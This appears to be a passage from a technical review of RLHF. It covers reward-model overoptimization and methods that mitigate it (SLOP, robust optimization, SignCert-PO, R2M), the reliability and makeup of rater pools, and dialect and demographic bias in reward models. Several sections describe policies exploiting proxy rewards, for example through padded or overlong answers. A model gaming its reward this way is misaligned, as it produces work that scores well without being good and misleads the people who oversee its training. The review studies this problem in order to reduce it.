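**Fitting the pressure to a few reliable judgments.** Instead of choosing a penalty in advance, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino estimate from examples how far to trust each model. Their method, SLOP, draws n answers from a language model and then picks one with probability proportional to

exp(ω₁ · s₁ + … + ω_m · s_m − s₁)

Each s is either a reward model's score for the answer or the logarithm of the probability a language model gives that answer. The last term avoids counting the first language model's probabilities twice, since that model wrote the answers. The algorithm adjusts the weights ω to maximize the average gold reward on a small set of examples with reliable judgments. If a reward model doesn't help, its weight can fall to zero.

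The first test used multiple-choice science questions with pictures. A vision-language model answered 63.4% correctly on its own. The researchers paired it with a simulated reward model whose accuracy they could set, and used 200 questions to fit the weight given to each. With a good reward model, the pair did better than either alone. As the reward model got worse, the pair's accuracy fell towards the language model's own 63.4%. When the reward model's accuracy was below 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the algorithm gave it a negative weight and treated its choice of an answer as evidence against that answer.

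The second test combined four small language models, using their probabilities to score answers to school mathematics problems. When Gemma-3-1B, one of the weaker models, wrote the answers, its accuracy was 43.7%. Choosing the answer with SLOP's highest weighted score raised accuracy to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best ordinary version of best-of-n. When the strongest model wrote the answers, SLOP and best-of-n were nearly equal, at 84.3% and 84.5%.

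SLOP doesn't change the policy's weights, and the researchers ran it on a single desktop graphics card. But a program could check the answers in both tests, and neither test used a reward model trained on human comparisons. For open-ended prompts, people would have to supply the 200 sets of judgments, and any bias those people share would affect the fitted weights.

### Discounting scores that could be wrong

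InfoRM, a method from 2024, aims to make the reward model itself less dependent on irrelevant details. Ono and colleagues list it among the methods that change reward model training, in this case with an information bottleneck. In general, such a model compresses each answer into a noisy internal code and predicts the rater's choice from that code. The loss charges for the information that the code keeps:

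loss = prediction loss + γ · information kept about the answer

Training with an information bottleneck tends to remove a detail that helps with only a few comparisons, because the penalty for keeping it outweighs the reduction in prediction error. This should reduce memorization of unusual wording, but it is less clear that it would prevent simple shortcuts. Separating long answers from short ones takes at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a bottleneck could easily keep length as a useful predictor.

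In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) leave the proxy reward unchanged and alter how the policy is trained. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation ρ on the starting policy's behavior. Many different true rewards fit that assumption, so they train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

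With both rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy to a mean of 0, the paper proves that

true gain ≥ ρ · P − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − P²)

P is the trained policy's average proxy reward. χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the starting policy's behavior. Subtracting P² reduces the penalty for movement that simply follows the proxy.

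Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.9, the proxy rewards are normally distributed, and the new policy draws only from the answers with the highest proxy rewards. If it draws from the top half, χ² is 1 and the guaranteed gain is 0.46 standard deviations. The guaranteed gain rises to 0.64 for the top 20%, then falls to 0.18 for the top 5% and −1.8 for the top 1%. Stronger selection keeps raising the proxy reward, but beyond some point the correlation no longer guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

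Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. In five reinforcement learning environments, policies trained with their method did better under the worst-case reward, which is not surprising because the method optimizes that quantity. These policies also had higher average rewards, and their performance varied less when the researchers changed the correlation between proxy and true reward.

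The guarantee is hard to apply to language models. If each complete answer counts as one action, a KL divergence of 10 nats implies a χ² of at least 22,000. At ρ = 0.9, the penalty would be about 65 standard deviations, far more than any plausible gain in proxy reward. The guarantee is therefore useful only for policies that stay very close to the starting model. The developer also has to estimate ρ, which requires some measure of the true reward.

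**Discounting fragile scores.** Ono and colleagues propose a test that needs less compute and can run during ordinary training. Many reinforcement learning algorithms sample a group of answers to each prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an advantage with the wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

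Their algorithm, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's output layer would have to change to reverse that sign:

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the answer's internal representation from the group average

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, and their representations lie 1 and 5 units from the average, so Δ is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5. The algorithm makes the second answer less likely because a small change to the reward model would have turned its positive advantage negative.

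The tests used a gold model on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to a human-written reference. Dr.GRPO is ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ensemble combines three reward models with the penalized mean. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained. AdvPO optimizes a pessimistic score based on how well the reward model's training data covers an answer.

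| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
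| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, but its margin over the next best method was sometimes small. On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training made both policies worse than their starting models, while SignCert-PO improved them. The larger policy's gain of 2.9 points was smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 3.4 points.

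The ensemble results suggest that disagreement penalties don't always help. The ensemble did worse than ordinary training in all four summary settings and better in both AlpacaFarm settings. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable, but larger members didn't help for Pythia 1B. Four of the ensemble's six results come from a single run.

SignCert-PO took about as long per training step as ordinary training (7.5 seconds for Pythia 1B), while AdvPO took 10.9 seconds. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed when the KL coefficient was only 0.001. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its win rate under the gold model, so a developer without a gold model might see smaller gains.

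SignCert-PO is better suited to uncertain scores than to consistent bias. If the reward model strongly favors long answers, a padded answer can have an advantage too large for small changes to the output layer to reverse, and SignCert-PO would treat that advantage as reliable.

### Retraining the reward model

In Ono and colleagues' experiment with ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Collecting new comparisons of those answers directly addresses this cause of overoptimization. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, it reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

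The drawback is that people have to judge answers in every round. Their new choices can correct errors that only the reward model makes, such as overrating the 2,000-word manual, but not errors that the raters share.

**Reweighting old comparisons.** Off-policy corrected reward modeling, a 2025 method described by Ono and colleagues, tries to adapt the reward model by importance weighting. An old answer counts more if the current policy is more likely to write it than the starting model was. The existing labels stay useful while the policy is close to the starting model, but as it moves away, a few comparisons receive nearly all the weight. By a standard approximation, n weighted samples carry as much information as n / (1 + χ²) ordinary ones, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the current policy from the starting model. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, 100,000 answers would carry less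 information than five ordinary ones. Reweighting also can't supply a judgment on a kind of answer that no rater saw.

**Adversarial training.** Developers can search for bad answers that the reward model scores highly, add them to its training data as losing answers, and retrain it before the policy learns to exploit these errors. It is hard to tell which high-scoring answers are bad without asking people about each one. One way is to look for answers on which reward models disagree. In the printer example, this would find the apology, which only Model 1 overrates, and retraining would teach Model 1 to score it lower. The search would miss the manual, which all three models overrate. Developers can also deliberately damage a good answer, for example by removing a necessary step. They then know the result is worse without relying on raters or on disagreement between models, but this method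 covers only the kinds of damage they think of.

**Using the policy's internal states.** *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* updates the reward model at every training step without new human labels. Its method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes an answer. An added attention module combines these with the reward model's own representation of the answer. The hidden states have little influence at first, but their influence grows as training continues.

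After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group as the winner and loser of a new comparison. It trains only the attention module and the output layer on these pairs, which takes far less compute than retraining the whole network. A second loss term spreads out the scores within each group, because the policy's answers become more alike during training and their scores bunch together.

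R2M raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-weight Llama policy trained with GRPO from 29.5% to 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. The answers also became shorter on average. With a smaller Qwen policy, the win rate rose from 22.7% to 25.8%. For Reddit summaries, it rose from 75.2% to 81.0%.

Variants of the Llama experiment suggest which parts of the method produced the gain. Updating only the output layer, without the hidden states, gave a win rate of 32.0%. Adding the hidden states without training the new parts gave 25.6%, which was lower than ordinary GRPO. In a parallel experiment with another algorithm, replacing the hidden states with random noise also gave worse results than ordinary training.

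R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment with that second algorithm. This is surprising because the new training pairs come from the reward model's own rankings. The hidden states may carry information about preferences that the original reward model lacked. But the procedure can't correct errors that put bad answers at the top of a group. If the reward model ranks a padded answer first and a correct one last, the update strengthens that ranking.

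### Delaying the decline or preventing it

A claim that a method prevents overoptimization holds only for the range tested. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports success for best-of-n sampling up to about 8.4 nats and for reinforcement learning runs of usually 3,000 steps. A decline could begin beyond those limits. The proof for the robust optimization result guarantees an improvement only close to the starting policy.

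The main results also rely on models, programs or known simulated rewards, not people, to judge the trained policy's answers. The table compares the methods that have reported experiments.

| Method | Extra cost | Main assumption | Judge | Effect on the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Little compute, but judgments to find the right strength | The best stopping point can be found | Gold model | Delays or avoids it, at the cost of some improvement |
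| Ensemble | Several reward models | Members make different errors | Gold model; models trained on human comparisons; PaLM 2 | Prevented in one study with a small KL penalty, only reduced in another |
| SLOP | Several answers per prompt and about 200 judged examples | The examples resemble later prompts | Correct answers | Falls back on the language model when the reward model is poor |
| Robust optimization | Estimating how far the policy has moved | The correlation with the true reward is known | Known true reward | Guarantees a minimum gain close to the starting policy |
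| SignCert-PO | Almost none | Wrong scores are fragile | Gold model | Prevented in some runs, but not with a very weak KL penalty |
| New comparisons | Labels in every round | Raters recognize the new errors | Gold model | Reduces it with each round |
| R2M | A small added module | The model ranks the best and worst answers correctly | Language models | Improves final win rates |

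## Who are the raters, and how reliable are their choices?

New comparisons correct a reward model's errors only if the raters recognize them. Most raters are contractors or crowdworkers whom developers pay to compare answers. OpenAI and Anthropic described their raters in some detail in 2022, but leading developers have since published much less about theirs.

### Two rater pools from 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the selection test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for about 75% agreement on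 each. They included the question about cultural groups because they could not legally hire people by demographic group.

Anthropic chose raters differently for its 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data. It mainly hired experienced US workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, and later others on Upwork. It kept those who produced the most work and did not filter them by agreement. These details come from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which surveyed the public documentation of six families of language models, including Anthropic's paper on the data.

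| | InstructGPT's raters | Anthropic's raters |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality or location | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | All in the US |
| Largest ethnic group | Southeast Asian (53%) | White (68%) |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Education | About 90% with a degree | More than 70% with a degree |

The InstructGPT percentages come from the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, so 22% is only about four people. In OpenAI's earlier summarization project, the 21 raters who answered a survey were more likely than the InstructGPT contractors to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

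The raters also worked under different instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the reward model's training data, but reversed that order when they evaluated the finished policy. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mostly let workers interpret both terms for themselves. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two.

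About 80% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted. Anthropic's workers knew what they were asking for because they wrote their own messages, but they were paid to write them.

### What developers disclose now

Chalkidis found no further information in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 through GPT-5 (August 2025) about who its raters are or how it selects them. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic stated that it works with several platforms that hire and manage the workers. Google stated that it considers gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" for Gemini, but did not say whether these include comparisons for reward models. Developers of the six model families explained the rating task fairly well but gave few details about how they chose and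 trained raters.

There is little sign that this has changed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that public sources rarely show whether the same workers both label harmful content and compare answers, or what material they have already seen. Outsiders therefore can't tell whose preferences the reward models behind today's leading systems predict.

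### Collections that identify individual raters

Public datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment link each judgment to a rater, so researchers can compare groups of raters or follow one person's choices. Verhoeven and colleagues used these two datasets to study memorization. Community Alignment also gives some prompts to several people, which makes it easier to separate differences in taste from differences in what people ask about.

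*PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings of harm instead of answer quality. One hundred people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They were recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and earned $15 an hour. They also completed surveys about their backgrounds and psychological traits. The paper reports systematic disagreement about harm and criticizes training methods that aim only for consensus.

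InstructGPT's developers tested whether differences between their own raters mattered. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out raters and 72.4% for the raters in the training data. The small drop suggests that the reward models had learned mostly shared preferences. But everyone in the test had passed the same selection process, so the result is weak evidence about people unlike any of the contractors.

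### How often do raters agree?

InstructGPT's raters, who had taken a selection test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that the test raised agreement. OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another at a similar rate to these contractors, about 73%, in the summarization project.

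An agreement rate limits how accurately any reward model can predict individual choices. Suppose that on every pair, 84% of raters prefer the same answer. Two random raters agree if both choose that answer or both choose the other one, which happens with probability

0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

Raters would agree 73% of the time if they split 84% to 16% on every pair. A reward model that always ranked the more popular answer first would then match an individual rater 84% of the time. But raters would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and in that case no reward model could match more than 73% of choices. InstructGPT's reward model, at 72.4%, could therefore be close to the limit or well below it.

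Raters can disagree even when they have the same tastes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer used personal information about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
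|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These raters had asked the questions themselves, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted, yet they preferred the same answer again only about two-thirds of the time. Two people with identical tastes who were as changeable as these raters would also agree only about 68% of the time. Researchers can't distinguish this instability from a real difference in preferences using a dataset with one choice per person.

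The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable. Even if all 75 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference would run from about −7 to 37. The judgments came from only ten people, so the result is even less certain. Some of the changes may also be small, because participants could call two answers "about the same", and moving from a slight preference to a tie counts as a change.

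The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model on only the 291 pairs with strong preferences. Anthropic's 2022 project similarly excluded ties and the weakest preferences. This removes many unreliable labels, but it also removes evidence that some pairs of answers are about equally good. A reward model trained on the rest can learn larger score gaps than raters' preferences justify.

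### Choices that may not express a preference

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, Converse found that answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this work to the data behind reward models. Their paper, from the machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes four kinds of response:

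- Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no view but must give one to complete the task.
- Constructed preferences are judgments that people form on the spot, based on whatever stands out at the time.
- Measurement artifacts come from misread answers, confusing scales or other faults in the rating process.
- Genuine preferences reflect a rater's actual values or tastes, although these may not be fully settled.

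A single choice looks the same in all four cases, so the paper proposes tests of consistency. Developers can ask the same question again later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or check whether a rater takes similar positions on related questions. For the first three tests, a rater's consistency is

consistency = number of repeated items with the same response / number of repeated items

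On a 100-point scale, scores within 15 points of each other can count as the same. None of these tests detects raters who apply the criteria consistently but understand them differently, such as when one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in PRISM in which the same person had scored nearly identical answers, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (19.9%). An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% across 43,933 pairs, but that count appears to require only that the prompts match. If so, it includes cases in which a user preferred one model's answer to another's, and 19.9% is the better measure of inconsistency.

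In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, answer and language model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive the second time.

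These proportions don't show how common each kind is in ordinary data, because the researchers selected only cases with large differences. They also inferred the kind partly from the topic. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a reason to prefer one score over another. But a user who compared a greeting with a better one from another model might have had a reason.

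PluriHarms also examined three pairs of differently worded prompts that its researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same person's harm ratings for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for questions about software security, and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

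The two reactor prompts may not have been fully equivalent. One had an average rating of 80 and the other 65, while the averages within each of the remaining two pairs were almost equal. Raters may have seen a real difference in danger, or one version may just have sounded more alarming. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

Random choices by raters shrink the score gap that a reward model learns between two answers, but the better answer still scores higher. Suppose raters would normally choose the better answer 73% of the time, and 20% of them instead pick at random. The observed share falls to 0.8 · 73% + 0.2 · 50%, or about 68%, and the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.8. But a bias that raters share, such as a consistent response to alarming words, would not average out.

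### Does filtering remove noise or opinions?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result concerns what happens when developers exclude inconsistent raters. They report that this changed the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. The measure of inconsistency behind this result doesn't use repeated questions. Instead, it takes a rater's scores for prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and calculates

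inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within the theme / average variance in random sets of that rater's scores

Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 0 means the rater scores all prompts on the theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means the theme doesn't affect how much the scores vary. Three language models assigned the themes, and the researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on.

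The half of the raters with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and a rater's ratio correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating. Excluding the raters with higher ratios therefore makes the standard of harm stricter.

To measure the effect on majority decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict than panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The paper does not give the total number of prompts in this simulation, so readers can't use these counts to confirm the 18.6%.

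A careful rater can easily look inconsistent on this measure. Suppose a rater scores five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how much personal data each would expose, and would give the same scores again next week. If this rater's scores vary as much on other themes, the ratio is about 1. Another rater who gives every privacy request 80 and every request about money 20 has a ratio of 0 on both themes. The filter would keep the second rater and might exclude the first, although both raters' scores are stable.

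Filtering could therefore remove a minority's views, especially if those people judge requests by their details and are more permissive as a result. The results are somewhat reassuring about demographic groups, because age, ethnicity, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio among 97 raters, although the study could not rule out small effects. But people who share an unusual view of harm may differ in age and ethnicity, so filtering could still exclude them. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

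In OpenAI's selection test, a candidate who consistently disagreed with the researchers' rankings was less likely to be hired. Excluding raters for inconsistent answers to repeated questions would be fairer, because a person with an unusual but stable view would pass. The paper suggests repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items. In its example, five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

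It recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is enough to find only extreme cases. With 20 repeats, a rater who repeats 70% of their choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. A developer who excluded everyone below 60% would lose many ordinary raters by chance.

### Instructions, screens and fatigue

The way researchers ask for a judgment can change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher score. Survey answers also shift when people can respond "I don't know". These effects matter because projects collect ratings differently. InstructGPT's contractors scored each answer and checked it for problems before ranking them all, and OpenAI encouraged ties between similar answers. Anthropic's workers had to pick one of two answers to continue the conversation.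 The same people might have produced different comparisons using the other company's interface, but neither project tested this.

Instructions can also require judgments that raters can't make reliably. OpenAI at first asked its contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. It replaced the question with ones about specific properties, such as violent content.

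There is still little direct evidence on how wording affects ratings. Besides the PluriHarms analysis, there is a study in which Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating changed significantly for one pair but not for the other.

Fatigue and distress may affect how raters compare answers, but this is so far a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent material for long hours with little support. They have no measurements from people comparing answers.

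They calculate that even a modest effect would matter. If strained raters make 20% of the comparisons, and strain raises their chance of choosing the more comforting answer from 50% to 65%, the overall share of comparisons won by that answer rises to 53%. This adds 0.12 to the score gap between the two answers. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the policy's odds of giving the comforting answer by 3.3.

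Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to look for this pattern. With timestamps and rater identities, researchers could test whether choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable after controlling for the topic, the language model and changes in the instructions. Outsiders could also test whether language models are unusually comforting on distressing topics but not on neutral ones. That difference could have other causes, including a developer's deliberate choice of tone. Only developers have the records that link each rater's choices to what that person had seen before.

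## Does a reward model inherit bias from its raters or from its base model?

A reward model's bias can come from the raters' choices, from the prompts and answers they judged, or from its base model, the language model that the developer turned into a reward model. The most direct way to test the raters' influence is to use different raters and keep everything else the same.

The helpdesk company could ask technicians and office workers to judge the same 10,000 pairs of answers in the same interface, then train a reward model on each group's choices with the same base model and settings. If the office workers' model scored reassurance higher, the raters would be the likely cause. But two reward models trained on the same choices can differ by chance, so the company would need several training runs per group to check that the difference between groups is larger than the chance variation.

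OpenAI's 2022 test for InstructGPT, in which reward models predicted the preferences of held-out raters almost as well as those of the raters they were trained on, did not change the rater pool in this way. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The held-out raters had therefore received the same guidance as the others, and they had also passed the same selection test.

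### Replacing the raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, came closer to the ideal design. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each rated five answers from a shared set of 1,761. The prompts were about gender, and the answers came from a language model without safety filters, so some were offensive. Participants rated each answer's toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on five-point scales.

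Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe changes in the odds of a higher rating. People in the same group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha within groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

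The researchers then used DPO to train a separate policy on each group's ratings. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison and repeated the experiment with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion weights. GPT-4o-mini scored the policies' answers. The table compares the differences between groups with the effect of training on everyone's ratings, relative to a model without this training.

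| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the groups' policies | Effect of training on everyone's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.242 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | +0.083 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | +0.083 |

All three differences between groups were statistically significant and consistent across the seven base models. The difference was about a seventh of the whole effect of training for toxicity and more than half for emotional awareness. These ratios are rough because the single-group policies were trained on fewer ratings. Changing the rating scale mattered about as much as changing the raters' gender. Policies trained on five-point ratings scored 0.044 lower on toxicity than those trained on yes-or-no ratings.

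In each comparison, the policy trained on ratings from the group that judged the original answers more strictly scored better. But GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect the stricter groups' standards, in which case the policies trained on the other groups' ratings would score worse even if those groups preferred them. GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time, which doesn't rule this out.

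The experiment is good evidence that raters' judgments can carry over to a policy. It involved no separate reward models, although a DPO policy is an implicit one. The groups also rated answers from the same set, but not everyone rated every answer, so some of the difference between groups could come from which answers each group saw.

Other experiments use PRISM, where people judge answers in their own conversations, so changing the raters also changes the prompts and answers being judged. Verhoeven and colleagues note that a rater's first choice affects what they see next, because the language model they prefer in the first turn writes all the answers in later turns.

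Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, selected 145 PRISM raters by lottery, with quotas that matched US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. They used DPO to train Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on these raters' comparisons, then evaluated the models against 75 principles from a separate, representative US panel. The models trained on the 145 raters' comparisons consistently ranked above those trained on the full dataset, and the advantage grew with model size.

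The panel members' opinions may explain this result, but so may their conversations. If they asked more questions relevant to the 75 principles, their data would be more useful for this test even if everyone judged answers alike. Sana and colleagues also tried keeping all the data but giving more weight to raters whom the lottery was more likely to select. This also did better than the unweighted full dataset, but the same ambiguity remains because the weighting applies to raters' prompts as well as their judgments.

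The problem also affects tests on held-out raters. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on adjusting reward models to individual raters, trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM users and tested it on 278 others, where it correctly predicted 64.0% of choices. Some of the errors may come from the new users' tastes and some from their new prompts, but we can't tell how much each contributes from the 64.0% figure alone.

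### Dialect

Many studies look for bias in finished reward models. They can establish how a model responds to a change in its input, but the cause of that response is harder to identify.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench and used automatic rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in that dialect. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They assumed that the better answer was still better after the rewriting.

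All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten comparisons, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In the PIN example, one model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but scored the refusal lower when the text was in African American Language.

The models also gave lower scores to the answers rewritten in African American Language. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 in favor of mainstream English. All 17 models scored mainstream English answers higher even when the prompt was in African American Language. A policy trained against them would be rewarded for answering speakers of that dialect in mainstream English.

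Results on human-written text were mixed. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly from social media, each with a human translation into mainstream English. Six reward models significantly favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. However, these texts had no prompts and were unlike the chatbot answers that reward models usually score. The pronunciation rules used in the automatic rewriting had received 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning in an earlier evaluation, but only 3.01 for naturalness, so some of the penalty on rewritten text may be for awkwardness.

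Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models lose accuracy on African American Language partly because their training comparisons contain little of it. This gap in the prompts and answers could lower accuracy even if every rater judged the dialect fairly. Raters who see the dialect as less polite could produce the same bias, and so could a base model that learned this attitude from its pretraining text. The study did not retrain any reward model, so it can't distinguish these causes.

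### Opinions of demographic groups

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions on topics such as politics, science and relationships. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted these scores into probabilities with the same exponential rule as the Bradley-Terry model, extended to several options, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For questions with ordered options,

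alignment = 1 − distance between the two distributions / (number of options − 1)

The distance measures how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 means the distributions are identical.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, based on PRISM, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But when groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the order was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and close to zero for citizenship (0.05). The groups that the models matched most closely included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

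That result doesn't suggest that reward models simply adopt their raters' opinions, since most of the raters whom OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2022 had degrees. But Elle did not compare the reward models with the people who labelled the models' training data, so the study can't settle the question.

The measure could also explain some of the agreement between models. Suppose a reward model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question the same score, which converts to a probability of 50% for each. Its alignment is 0.9 with a group that splits 60 to 40, but 0.6 with a group that splits 90 to 10. A model that has learned nothing about the question therefore appears closer to groups with divided opinions. Several models with weak preferences could rank the groups similarly for this reason alone.

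Elle also tested the models for stereotyping, and they differed more on this. On one test, two of the seven tended to favor stereotyped answers, while two others favored the response that the answer was unknown. Describing a demographic group in the prompt did not reliably bring a model's scores closer to that group's opinions. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

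### Identity prefixes

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models, which let them compare behavior before and after training. They added a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged. Each reward model took two answers together as input and scored how much better the first was.

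In their main example, they trained Llama 2 7B on comparisons from a Reddit forum for legal advice, which came from upvotes on comments, not from paid raters. The model preferred an answer prefixed with "I am a woman." to the same answer without a prefix in 98.8% of cases. It also preferred an answer prefixed with "I am a man." to one without a prefix in 93.0% of cases, so much of the effect was a preference for any self-description. When both answers had a prefix, the model preferred the one with "I am a woman." in 90.5% of cases.

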